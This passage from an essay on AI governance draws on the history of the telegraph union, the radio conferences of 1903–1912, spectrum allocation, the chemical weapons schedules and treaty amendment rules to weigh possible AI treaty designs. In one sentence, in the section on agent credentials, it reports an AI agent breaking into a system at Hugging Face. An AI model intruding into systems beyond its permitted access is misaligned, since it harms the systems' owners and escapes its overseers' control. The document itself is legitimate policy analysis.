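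Neither country was cut off. The western regional union had accepted telegrams in English even though Britain was not a member, and some British companies had agreed to follow its rules. The Paris convention did not extend its uniform international tariff to companies and states that rejected its rules. It also denied senders a refund on registered telegrams if an outsider caused the delay or error. Staying outside the union therefore made telegrams more expensive and less dependable.

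The union's influence was limited mainly over the long undersea cables, which private firms owned. Tworek and Müller write that these firms kept prices so high that only large companies and wealthy people could use the cables. The union tried to influence these prices but failed, because a union of equals had little to offer a company that owned the only cable. The cable companies were happy to share technical standards, which brought them traffic, but lower prices would have cost them money.

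### A "Peace Congress" with other motives

The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, closed the Paris conference by calling it a "veritable Peace Congress". Austria and Prussia had both signed the convention, but they went to war the next year. Prussia's telegraph delegate, Franz von Chauvin, ran its battlefield telegraphs.

Historians have also found self-interested reasons for the agreement. Balbi and colleagues found in the Swiss archives that France's first invitations left out Austria, whose network led to eastern Europe, although according to ITU's anniversary history France invited every European country except Britain. Switzerland lobbied to include Austria. A Swiss minister warned that without Austria, France would be at the centre of the European network and Switzerland at its edge. Switzerland also relied on transit fees from foreign telegrams to cover its losses on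 domestic ones. At the conference, it helped win a rule that telegrams should take the cheapest route, which would send many of them through Switzerland because its transit fee was the lowest in Europe.

*The Micro-politics of International Commissions* (2025), a study of the Paris delegates, adds France's imperial interests to these motives. France had just taken control of southern Vietnam and wanted a reliable route for messages through the Austrian, Ottoman and Russian networks. Prussia and Austria were competing to lead a united Germany, and a treaty limited to cables and prices let France work with both without taking sides.

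These motives make the union a more relevant model for AI, since the United States and China are unlikely to cooperate out of friendship. But a shared need was not enough to produce an agreement. It also took a complete draft from France and the help of Switzerland, which was on good enough terms with both sides to bring them together.

### AI standards that could work in the same way

The protocols AI agents use to communicate are the closest AI equivalent of Morse code. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside software and data, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu also supported it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, lets agents pass tasks between them. By the end of 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, oversaw both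 protocols.

Developers didn't need a treaty to adopt a common agent protocol, because one that insisted on its own would have lost access to thousands of tools, much as a state with its own telegraph code would have lost traffic. Faveri and colleagues describe a similar outcome for the internet, whose protocols beat a more formal international design because engineers already had them working. Governments may therefore have less to do for agent protocols than they did for telegraphs, which they owned.

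Identification is less advanced. In February 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, started an initiative on agent standards, including standards for how agents prove who they are and what they may do. Websites could then turn away agents without valid credentials, which would give honest developers good reason to obtain them. Common credentials would make ordinary traffic easier to trace, but they would not stop an agent that breaks into a system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

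Shared methods for testing AI models create some of the same incentive to adopt common rules. If countries accept one another's results, a developer can test a model once instead of in each market, and a laboratory that uses its own method produces results that nobody else can use. In November 2024, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed a network to work on shared methods. They have run the same tests on the same models to find out why their results differ. The network includes the United States and Britain but not China.

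In February 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing them. The framework is voluntary, so companies can still withhold embarrassing incidents, and China is not an OECD member.

American and Chinese experts work together in the joint AI committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, and a company can meet it without showing that any particular model is safe. Work on more specific standards is slow, and Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

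### Why limits on capability are different

Suppose governments agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and one country secretly uses ten times that many. Its AI agents can still use the common protocols, and its laboratories can still run the shared tests on its older models and file incident reports in the right format. The country keeps the kind of connections that held the telegraph union together, and it gains a more capable model.

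Each new member of a telegraph union gives the others more to lose by leaving, whereas each new member of an agreement to hold back may increase the reward for cheating, because a cheater would have fewer competitors.

Governments could try to create the missing penalty by refusing to connect to any model without a certificate from agreed tests. This might work quite well against a company that needs foreign customers. But other countries would first have to discover the violation, which would again require inspectors. In the example of 20 members, a violator loses 19 if excluded. If the others detect only half of all violations, the expected loss is 9.5, so a violator who gains 10 still comes out ahead. A company or an army that used a forbidden model only on its own computers might not need a foreign connection.

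Exclusion also hurts the countries that impose it. Members of the telegraph union kept exchanging messages with London before Britain joined, because their merchants had business there. Companies that relied on American or Chinese models would likewise press their governments to preserve access to them.

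## How radio treaties dealt with a dominant company and a shared resource

In the early 1900s, Guglielmo Marconi's company led the new business of wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio between ships and the coast. The company used the threat of disconnection to win customers. It usually leased its equipment and supplied the operators, who had orders not to exchange ordinary messages with ships that used another maker's sets.

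### Marconi's refusal and the conference of 1903

Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States in 1902 on a liner with German radio equipment. Near the Isle of Wight, the Marconi operators on shore broke off contact when they realised the equipment was German, according to *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903). The emperor called a conference, and nine states met in Berlin in August 1903.

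Marconi's refusal to exchange messages with rivals' sets made commercial sense. Suppose 100 ships have radio, 80 with Marconi sets and 20 with a rival's. A shipowner can reach 80 ships with a Marconi set but only 20 with the rival's. If reaching each ship is worth 1, the rival has to make up a difference of 60 through better quality or a lower price. If every station has to answer every other, both sets reach all 100 ships, and the buyer can choose on quality and price alone. The same network effect had held the telegraph union together, but in radio one company owned the network.

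Germany proposed that coast stations and ships exchange messages whatever radio system they used, and that governments license only operators who agreed to this. Its delegates complained that Lloyd's of London had promised to use only Marconi sets in its stations and to ignore ships that carried other sets, according to the minutes, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903). Germany also had an industry to protect, since its main radio makers had just merged into one firm, Telefunken.

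The company's defenders fairly complained that Marconi had paid for most of the stations and that free use would benefit owners of cheap sets. Refusing to communicate with other systems also helped protect Marconi's patents, which its rivals disputed. The Italian delegate Luigi Solari added that different systems could not work together reliably. He proposed adopting the best one for the time being, and his praise of Marconi's system suggests he almost certainly meant that one.

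Britain's delegate, J. C. Lamb, said his government had no legal power over messages to ships beyond its waters. If exchanging messages became mandatory anyway, he wanted the company compensated, perhaps through a higher charge for messages from rival sets. Most other delegations rejected this. The surcharge would have addressed the complaint about free use, but a high enough one would have had much the same effect as refusing the messages.

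The French delegate replied to Lamb that laws can change, and that the longer governments waited, the more private interests they would injure. Parliament did give the British government control over radio the next year. Contracts were a more lasting obstacle, since Italy had promised to use Marconi equipment for 14 years and the British navy had adopted it too.

### The compromise of 1906

In November 1906, twenty-seven states signed a convention in Berlin that required coast stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of which radio system they used. The American delegation had answered the technical objection to this requirement by pointing out that the US Navy was already using eight systems together (Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*).

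Messages between ships caused more trouble. In 1903 the Americans had opposed requiring ships to exchange them, because nobody could enforce the rule on the high seas, but now they insisted on it. Tower describes a British delegate promising to fight the Americans "tooth and nail", since the rule would have broken Britain's agreements with Marconi. Publicly, the British called the rule impracticable and an improper restriction of individual rights, according to the Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy*.

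The conference moved the ship-to-ship rule into a separate agreement, which 21 of the 27 states signed. Britain, Italy and Japan were among those that did not. The main treaty let a government exempt some coast stations if it opened others nearby that served everyone. Italy signed the main treaty on the understanding that it would not ratify until its Marconi contracts ended or it could renegotiate them, according to the Government Printing Office's *International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912). Armed forces were exempt from most of the rules, but they had to answer distress calls and avoid interference as far as possible.

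These exceptions weakened the treaty, but they kept the company's home government in it. Without Britain, the rule would not have applied to many of the stations that had caused the dispute.

The United States had pushed hardest for the duty but then failed to ratify the treaty. American radio companies lobbied against it, and one told Congress that all it asked was "to be let alone". In late 1911, after more than five years of argument had failed, the treaty's members withdrew the United States' invitation to the next conference, in London. The threat of having no say in the next set of rules worked within months. *Achievement of Federal Regulation* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that the Senate reopened the matter in February and approved the treaty early in April 1912.

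### Did the Titanic produce the rules of 1912?

The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. The Californian had stopped less than 20 miles away, but its only radio operator had gone off duty after 16 hours. The Carpathia's operator happened to be listening after his hours and heard the distress call from 58 miles away. The ship rescued about 700 people.

Work on the radio rules that popular accounts often credit to the Titanic disaster began before the ship sank. Delegates in Berlin agreed in 1906 to meet again in London, originally in 1911. Their treaty already gave distress calls "absolute priority", although an ITU history places the London conference after the disaster and credits it with giving them priority. National Geographic traces the US Radio Act of 1912 to the Senate's inquiry into the sinking, but Howeth says a Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the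 bill before the ship sank, though he thinks the disaster made sure that it passed.

| Rule | Before the Titanic sank | Agreed in London in July 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| SOS signal and priority for distress calls | In the 1906 rules | Kept |
| Exchange between ships with different systems | In a side agreement without Britain, Italy or Japan | In the main treaty |
| Listening for calls | No general duty for ships | Constant on ships in the top class; at least ten minutes an hour on those in the second |
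| Emergency radio | No international rule | Six hours of independent power on ships in the top two classes |

The disaster probably mattered most for the last two rows, though others had seen the need there too. Australia asked for a six-hour emergency battery in proposals printed in 1912, but it is unclear whether it did so before or after the sinking.

Britain, Italy and Japan accepted the ship-to-ship duty in the conference's first days, according to an official notice in *Ocean Weather Warnings* (1912), from Marconi's own magazine, The Marconigraph. The disaster must have made refusal harder to defend. The commercial quarrel had also eased by then, because Marconi's Belgian affiliate and Telefunken had set up a joint company in 1911 to run radio on German ships.

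The new treaty also had somewhat better means of enforcement. Ships needed a radio licence, which foreign officials could ask to see in port. Under the regulations in HMSO's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), if a ship kept breaking the rules and its government did nothing, another government could tell its own coast stations to refuse the ship's messages. This penalty needed no vote, though the ship's government could ask for arbitration.

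The delegates signed 81 days after the sinking. They could move so quickly because they had a treaty to amend, a meeting already scheduled and officials who knew the subject. They could only urge governments to require radio on ships. In January 1914, a separate conference included that requirement in the first convention on safety at sea, but the First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned.

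An earlier accident had led to only limited reform. In January 1909 the liner Republic collided with another ship off Nantucket. Its radio operator called for help, and all but six people survived. Congress responded with a law requiring larger passenger ships to carry a radio and one operator, but did nothing about the chaos on the air. Howeth thinks the law reassured the public and took the pressure off Congress. The Californian had the radio and one operator that the law called for, but the operator was asleep when the Titanic called for help.

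For AI, this history supports drafting rules and agreeing on a meeting place before a disaster. It gives weaker support to the idea that governments and companies will act without one, since Britain, the United States and the shipping companies all knew about single operators and had done little. Incidents like those of 2026, which alarmed people but killed nobody, could easily lead to an AI equivalent of the 1910 law.

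### How countries share the radio spectrum

Two radio stations that use the same frequency in the same area can make each other inaudible. The 1906 rules dealt with this by setting aside two wavelengths for public messages at sea, 300 and 600 metres (1,000 and 500 kilohertz). That was no longer enough once broadcasters, aircraft and long-distance services also wanted frequencies.

A 1927 conference in Washington drew up the first international table of frequency allocations and a system for notifying others of the frequencies in use, according to ITU's *Advancing innovation and technical standards*. The current Radio Regulations are more than 2,000 pages long and cover over 40 kinds of service.

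The system works in three stages. First, governments jointly allocate each band of frequencies to one or more services, such as aircraft navigation or satellite television. A national regulator then assigns a frequency within the band to a particular station. If the station could affect other countries, or its owner wants international protection, the regulator notifies the ITU. ITU staff check the notice against those allocations and, for many services, against the stations already on file. If it passes, they enter it in the Master International Frequency Register.

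A registered station has a right to recognition, which means that other governments must take it into account when they later assign frequencies. If a new station violates the frequency allocation table and causes harmful interference to a properly registered one, the new station's government must stop the interference. Harmful interference means a signal that endangers a safety service or seriously degrades or repeatedly interrupts any other radio service. The ITU can investigate and publish its findings, but it cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter.

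Governments mostly comply because interference usually hurts both sides, but whether it does depends on the relative strength of the signals. Suppose a 5-kilowatt station and a 100-watt station share a frequency, each with listeners 10 km away and the other station's listeners 40 km away. If signal strength falls with the square of distance, the powerful station's listeners receive it 800 times more strongly than the weak one and notice no interference. The weak station's listeners receive the powerful one about three times more strongly than their own. The owner of the powerful station therefore has little reason to change frequency.

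People also interfere with radio signals on purpose. Howeth (1963), in *Renewed Efforts to Establish Control*, describes how commercial operators in the United States tried to block one another's messages before radio was regulated. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to end interference with European satellites. Engineers had traced the interference to Russian territory, but knowing who was responsible did not make Russia stop.

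### First-come rights and satellite orbits

Registration favours whoever applies first. This caused little resentment while frequencies were plentiful, but communications satellites made the problem much worse. A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still in the sky. If satellites using the same frequencies must be two degrees apart, the orbit has room for only 180 of them. Developing countries feared that the best positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite.

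In 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed the parts of the orbit above them as their territory. Other governments rejected the claim because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate outer space. But developing countries had a majority of votes in the ITU and won some of what they wanted there. In 1977 a conference planned positions and channels for broadcasting satellites outside the Americas, and a second conference did so for the Americas in 1983. Two more conferences, in 1985 and 1988, reserved for every country at least one position in certain other frequency bands.

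Most satellite services still operate on a first-come basis. A government files its plans, negotiates with those that filed earlier and normally has seven years to bring the satellite into use. The deadline is meant to discourage claims for satellites that nobody intends to build. Governments can be tempted to make such claims because orbital positions can be rented out. In the late 1980s, Tonga applied for 16 positions, ended up with about six and rented out some of them.

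A reserved orbital position resembles the computing time that an AI treaty might set aside for poorer members. But an orbital position costs little to keep and is still there when its owner is ready to use it. Reserved computing time requires chips, which someone has to buy and which lose value every year even if nobody uses them.

### Broadcasting into other countries

Satellites also made it possible to broadcast television directly to homes in another country. The Soviet Union and many developing countries wanted broadcasters to get the receiving government's consent first. The United States objected that this would allow censorship. In 1972 a UN resolution calling for principles on the subject passed by 102 votes to 1, with only the United States against. Ten years later the General Assembly voted 107 to 13 to adopt principles saying that such broadcasts should be based on agreements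 with the receiving states. The resolution was not binding, and most of the countries able to provide such a service had opposed it or abstained.

An ITU conference in 1971 had already adopted a rule that partly required consent. It requires the designers of broadcasting satellites to limit signals over other countries as far as practicable, unless those countries agree. The rule does not mention programme content, and governments that would not accept a right to block foreign programmes accepted this restriction on where antennas point.

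In the wider dispute, developing countries used UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to campaign for a "new world information and communication order" that would reduce their dependence on Western news agencies and networks. The campaign went badly, and the United States left UNESCO in 1984, followed by Britain in 1985. Schoemaker (2026), in *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI*, blames the campaign's poor result on the concentration of power among Western states and companies. He recommends spreading AI governance over many forums with room for non-governmental groups, because powerful opponents can abandon a single forum. Using many forums protects the discussion, but the United States could still have ignored the outcome if UNESCO had been one of ten.

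### Krasner's argument about power

The political scientist Stephen Krasner used this history in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) to criticise theories that treat international institutions mainly as solutions to shared problems. A problem often has several workable solutions, and states disagree about which to choose, as with standards A and B in the telegraph table. Krasner argues that power decides which one they adopt. A powerful state can influence who takes part, set the rules or move first, and use threats or rewards to change what others gain from each choice.

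Until the 1927 conference, countries had divided frequencies by political jurisdiction, which suited Europe's government-run networks. John explains in *When Techno-Diplomacy Failed* that the conference switched to allocation by service, which favoured technically advanced operators, including American companies. Either system could have limited interference, but the one adopted suited the United States, which hosted the conference and had some of the world's strongest radio companies.

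Krasner found agreed rules for the radio spectrum and international telecommunications, where a failure to coordinate leaves everyone worse off. He found almost none for broadcasting across borders or photographing other countries from space, because strong states could act without anyone's cooperation. A country that disliked foreign radio could try to jam it, as the Soviet Union did for decades.

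He is probably right about which rules win, but institutional design made more difference than his argument suggests. The separate ship-to-ship agreement let Britain stay in the 1906 treaty until it was ready to accept the whole rule. Equal votes helped countries without satellites reserve positions in orbit, though power still limited what they could get, since the reservations covered only some bands.

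His distinction suggests that the United States and China could agree to use common methods for testing AI and would argue mainly over whose to use. Limits on training look more like cross-border broadcasting, because a government with enough chips can train a model without help from the countries that object.

### Where the AI parallels hold

The comparison between AI companies and Marconi is strongest on market power. A few AI companies have close ties to their home governments, as Marconi did. As Britain and Italy found, contracts with a dominant company can limit what a government is able to agree to in later negotiations. Governments that buy AI systems now could avoid this by including a clause that lets them change the terms if a treaty requires it.

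A duty to connect, however, would do little about dangerous capabilities. It broke Marconi's hold by opening his network to rivals, and the AI version would open large platforms to other companies' agents. That might help competition, but it would also give a badly controlled agent access to more systems. Marconi's refusal was also impossible to hide, since the crew of every ship he turned away knew about it.

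The comparison between unsafe AI and radio interference depends on when the danger appears.

| Conduct | Does it usually hurt the offender? | Can other countries detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental radio interference | Yes, if the stations are similarly powerful | Yes, and they can locate the transmitter |
| Deliberate jamming | Not much | Yes |
| An AI agent attacking foreign computers | Perhaps, through lawsuits or lost customers | Often, though its origin may be unclear |
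| An unsafe training run | Only if the model later causes harm | Rarely, without inspectors or informants |

An AI agent loose on the internet is therefore something like a radio transmitter that causes interference, and governments could handle complaints about it the same way. The victim's government would report the attack to the government of the country it came from, which would have to find the operator and stop the attack. This system is less suited to training runs, because other governments would have nothing to report until it may be too late.

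A register of large training runs would also lack the incentive that radio registration offers. Governments register radio stations to protect them from interference, so even a government that cares nothing for the common good has a reason to file. Registering a training run would give the developer no protection and would let competitors see what it was doing. The treaty would have to offer some other benefit, such as easier export licences for chips or automatic acceptance of the developer's test results abroad.

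## How rules are revised and what part companies play

A register of large training runs would need a definition of "large", and somebody would have to keep updating it as methods improved. International bodies differ greatly in how easily they can make such changes, depending largely on which document contains the rule and who must consent to a revision.

### A short treaty and a long rulebook

The telegraph convention of 1865 mixed lasting principles, such as everyone's right to send telegrams, with details such as the price of ten extra words, so members had to reopen the treaty to change either. In the winter of 1871–72, they asked the union's bureau to separate the permanent rules from the details, according to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871-1872)*.

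In St Petersburg in 1875, the telegraph union's members cut its convention from 65 articles to 21 and moved the details into separate regulations. Technical delegates could revise the regulations at periodic conferences but could not change the convention. According to ITU, members did not change it until 1932.

The regulations changed much more often. ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (London, 1879)* lists six conferences between 1879 and 1908, five to seven years apart. Delegates could also add rules for a new technology without negotiating a separate treaty. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and in 1885 delegates added five paragraphs on telephones to the telegraph regulations, including a ten-minute limit on calls when other people were waiting. Those five paragraphs had grown to fifteen articles by 1903, according to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference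 (London, 1903)*.

The system looked slower on paper, because the 1875 text, translated in ITU's *International Telegraph Convention*, let a revision take effect only after every government had approved it. Presumably governments found few revisions worth blocking. Under the current ITU constitution, revised regulations apply provisionally to any state that signed them without objecting, and a state that does not announce a decision within 36 months counts as having agreed. World radio conferences met nine times between 1995 and 2023, at intervals of two to five years.

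The radio conferences move quickly partly because of their subject. The ITU has been much slower on subjects that divide its members. It revised its general rules on international telecommunications in 1988 and again in 2012, when many Western governments refused to sign. In January 2026 a working group was still discussing possible next steps, according to the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities.

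### Why the nuclear texts stay as they are

Article VIII of the NPT makes the treaty nearly impossible to amend. A majority of all parties must approve any amendment, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member Board at the time, so more than 30 governments have a veto. An approved amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

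The IAEA's statute is only a little easier to change. Two thirds of members, or 119 of 178 states, have to accept an amendment. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces four attempts to change the make-up of the Board. Members finished negotiating the first enlargement in 1961, and it took effect in 1963. The second took from 1970 to 1973, and a change adopted in 1984 took effect in 1990. An amendment adopted in 1999, which would add eight seats, had still not taken effect in 2026. Countries gain little by ratifying it quickly, and each state that joins the agency can raise the number of acceptances required.

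The Additional Protocol gave IAEA inspectors new powers without amending the Nonproliferation Treaty, because each state signs it separately with the agency. The IAEA still took six years to approve the protocol after the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, and inspectors lack the new powers in states that decline to sign, where they need them most.

### How a nerve agent got onto the list

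The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure falls between these extremes. A government that wants to change the schedules of chemicals sends its proposal to the OPCW's director general, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council supports the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change passes. If anyone objects, all the members decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the OPCW announces it, without ratification.

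Despite this procedure, the lists stayed the same for 23 years. Published accounts had long described Soviet research on the "novichok" family of nerve agents (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*), but members considered listing them only after the attack on Sergei Skripal in March 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding them. Russia objected at first but agreed once other members accepted additions of its own (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). Members approved the changes on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW 2019, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*), 27 months after the attack.

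The delay did less damage than it might have, because the general-purpose criterion already banned these agents as weapons. The new listing mainly added duties to declare them and accept inspections. Two months after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent that the OPCW found was not on the updated list. Kelle sensibly concludes that lists alone cannot implement a broad ban, and recommends that members reaffirm the general-purpose criterion.

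### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been negotiating about AI for years. In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, agreed to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. They have met in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. In *UN* (2025), Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of using the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty, which more than 120 countries favour.

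At a conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. Delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Experts now have two years to draw up rules, which may or may not be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

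"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). He was right about the pace, but diplomacy was slow partly because several military powers did not want binding limits, and the consensus rule let them delay without leaving the talks.

Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could go ahead without those that oppose it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3. Supporters of a landmine ban took a similar route in 1996. They left the Geneva forum that now discusses autonomous weapons and had a treaty ready to sign within 14 months. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The treaty was still useful because many countries gave up their mines, but a treaty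 on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was meant for.

### The intervals compared

AI companies work on a different timescale. Anthropic released new versions of Opus, then its largest model, in May, August and November 2025. In 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot reportedly feared that losing overseas chips would double the time between its major models to a year or more, which suggests it was releasing one about every six months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

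| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| Revisions of the ITU's radio rules since 1995 | 2 to 5 years apart |
| Novichoks added to the chemical schedules | 27 months from the attack to the rule taking effect |
| Additional Protocol after the discovery in Iraq | 6 years to approval, then each state's choice |
| Decision to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons | 13 years |
| Enlargement of the IAEA's Board adopted in 1999 | 27 years and still not in force |
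| Amendment of the NPT | None since 1968 |
| *New versions of Anthropic's Opus in 2025* | *About 3 months apart* |
| *Major Moonshot releases in 2026* | *About 6 months apart* |
| *Doubling of the length of tasks that models complete* | *About 7 months* |

A ban on listed uses would also cover later models, so not every release calls for a new rule. Slow revision matters most for rules that contain a number. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a threshold for training compute that members reset every four years would be 64 times too high by the end of each cycle. If they reset it every year, it would be less than three times too high.

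### Companies with a voice but no vote

Private firms owned many telegraph lines and cables, so the telegraph union had to deal with them early. According to ITU's *1900s*, they could accede to its convention from 1868 and attend its conferences from 1871. The chair of each conference decided which companies to admit. Those admitted could speak but not vote, and governments had to make sure that their companies followed the rules.

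In the 1920s the union set up standing technical committees that company engineers could join, and the ITU still has this arrangement. More than 800 companies and other organisations were members in 2022. A company needs its own government's approval to become a "Sector Member", and the full fee is 63,600 Swiss francs a year. Most of the new members listed for the radio and standards sectors in ITU's *Provisional Participation of Entities Dealing with Telecommunication Matters* (2026) pay half that, 31,800 francs.

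Such a sum would matter to a small charity but hardly to an AI company. According to Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*, fees and other restrictions make it hard for civil society groups to take part. Companies can also afford to send engineers to meetings all year, which may influence a technical standard more than a vote at the end, so letting only governments vote is a limited safeguard.

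### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

Nuclear treaties deal with companies indirectly. The state makes the promise and licenses the companies that run its reactors. If a company diverts uranium, the IAEA raises it with the government. The Chemical Weapons Convention works much the same way, but it affected far more private plants, and their owners helped design the inspections.

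This took almost two decades. According to *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012), independent scientists did much of the early work. In the early 1970s a Stockholm research institute brought Eastern and Western experts together to study whether accounting for phosphorus could show that a country was not making nerve agents. From the late 1970s the Pugwash movement, a network of scientists concerned with arms control, organised visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden. Negotiators and industry experts could discuss questions at its meetings that were not yet ready for formal talks.

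The major chemical producers disagreed about letting inspectors in, mostly because they feared for their trade secrets. In 1989 they met representatives of about 70 governments in Canberra and issued a joint statement backing a ban on chemical weapons. An Australian industry delegate told the Los Angeles Times (*Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*) that it was the first statement the global industry had ever made "on anything".

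American manufacturers then tried out the draft rules in seven full trial inspections. The burden on companies was light, according to a White House fact sheet from the 1997 ratification debate, in Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Fewer than 2,000 American companies would fall under the treaty, and more than 90% of them would have to do little more than fill in a two-page form each year. Only about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. The White House was campaigning for the treaty, but the industry's main trade association also supported it.

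Staying out would also have been expensive for the United States, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The manufacturers estimated that $500–600 million a year of American trade was at risk, which gave them a commercial reason to lobby for a treaty that would send inspectors into their own plants. An AI treaty could create a similar incentive if its members restricted the sale of chips or the rental of computing power to countries outside it.

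### Is AI different because companies lead it?

Private companies helped build the bomb. This weakens a common objection to the nuclear model, which is that the bomb was a government project whereas frontier AI is built by companies. DuPont built and ran the American plutonium reactors at Hanford during the war, although the government owned them. The telegraph, radio and chemical treaties all had to cover private businesses, including one as dominant as Marconi's. A treaty can cover an AI company in the usual way, through a government with the legal power to license it. Frontier developers would also be easier to supervise than chemical plants, because there are far fewer of them.

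A better version of the objection is that AI companies have more to lose than chemical manufacturers did. The manufacturers earned almost nothing from the weapons the treaty banned, so they could accept the ban with little effect on their main business. A limit on training frontier models would stop AI companies from improving the product they sell. They would probably fight it much harder, and their governments might take their side for the sake of tax revenue and military contracts.

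An industry's attitude toward arms control can change with the burden on its companies. The White House listed the American drug makers' association among the supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The association later opposed routine visits to its members' laboratories, where commercial secrets were more exposed. The visits were part of a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

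Governments employed or directly paid most of the people who understood nuclear weapons, whereas much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies. Officials who draft rules without the companies' help will make mistakes, but if they rely on that help, they may not notice when they are being misled.

### When companies help write their own rules

Companies can influence a treaty's design through recommendations that look technical. A developer might recommend a test that its own models pass easily, or a compute threshold just above what its next training run will use. An established company might support requirements that it can afford but that would be too expensive for a new rival.

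Chemical manufacturers made protecting trade secrets a priority, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections reflect this. It is hard to show that the companies' influence weakened the treaty much, because governments also wanted to protect secrets.

Industry has also tried to keep the OPCW's role narrow. The ICCA, the chemical industry's international association, argues that the treaty limits the OPCW's work on training and assistance. It also complains that some OPCW work on chemical safety could imply that the industry is "fundamentally unsafe". The ICCA may be right about what the treaty allows, but AI developers who had helped write a treaty on biological misuse could object in the same way if its secretariat started to study loss of control.

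Trying out the chemical inspections in real plants made them more workable, so excluding companies would be a poor answer. Governments would do better to have another source of knowledge as well, like the one Pugwash and the Stockholm institute gave them. For AI, that means public institutes and universities with enough computing power and access to models to check a company's advice. Officials could also publish companies' proposals and invite competitors to criticise them, because rivals have the expertise and the motive to spot a rule written to benefit another company.

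### Which procedure suits which AI rule

The ITU's procedure suits common formats for incident reports, methods of testing models, and credentials for AI agents. Companies could help draft these standards, governments could adopt them at regular conferences, and silence could count as consent. A country that was slow to adopt a new format would do little harm to the others. Yearly conferences would be better than one every four years, and should be feasible because an AI format affects less expensive equipment than a radio frequency does.

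A compute threshold or a list of controlled chips needs a revision procedure closer to the chemical one. A lower threshold should bind every member on the same day, because if it bound only the states that had ratified it, developers could move their training runs to a state that had not. Requiring consensus would be a mistake. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia used the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule to obstruct updates to the Arrangement's export control lists, after which other members introduced controls outside the Arrangement.

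Even the chemical procedure may be too slow, so negotiators could write the expected changes into the treaty from the start. For example, the threshold could halve every eight months unless members voted to stop it. If the true halving time was 5 months, the low end of the estimates, this threshold would be about 12 times too high after four years, while a fixed one would be about 780 times too high. If it was 14 months, the high end, this threshold would be about 6 times too low, while a fixed one would be about 11 times too high. The formula is closer in both cases, and governments could no longer weaken the rule by stalling.

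The treaty itself should set inspectors' powers, penalties and the rules on who may train frontier models. Slow amendment is partly an advantage here, because the United States and China would probably not admit inspectors if a technical committee could later widen their access by majority vote. But the negotiators would have to get those powers roughly right the first time.

Technical delegates can decide how to count the operations in a training run, but not whether a country should accept a limit on them. A small change to a threshold becomes political if it stops one country's leading company but not a rival country's. Governments notice such effects even in technical lists, as Russia's bargaining over the chemical schedules shows.

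An annex cannot settle how a treaty treats military use. After more than a century of radio conferences, states still keep their "entire freedom" over military radio under the ITU constitution, although they are supposed to avoid interference as far as possible. If an AI treaty had the same exemption, a government could go ahead with a forbidden training run by putting it under its defence ministry.

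## How rival national interests limit agreement

In August 1967, while American aircraft were bombing the Soviet Union's ally North Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They could work together on the treaty despite the war because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

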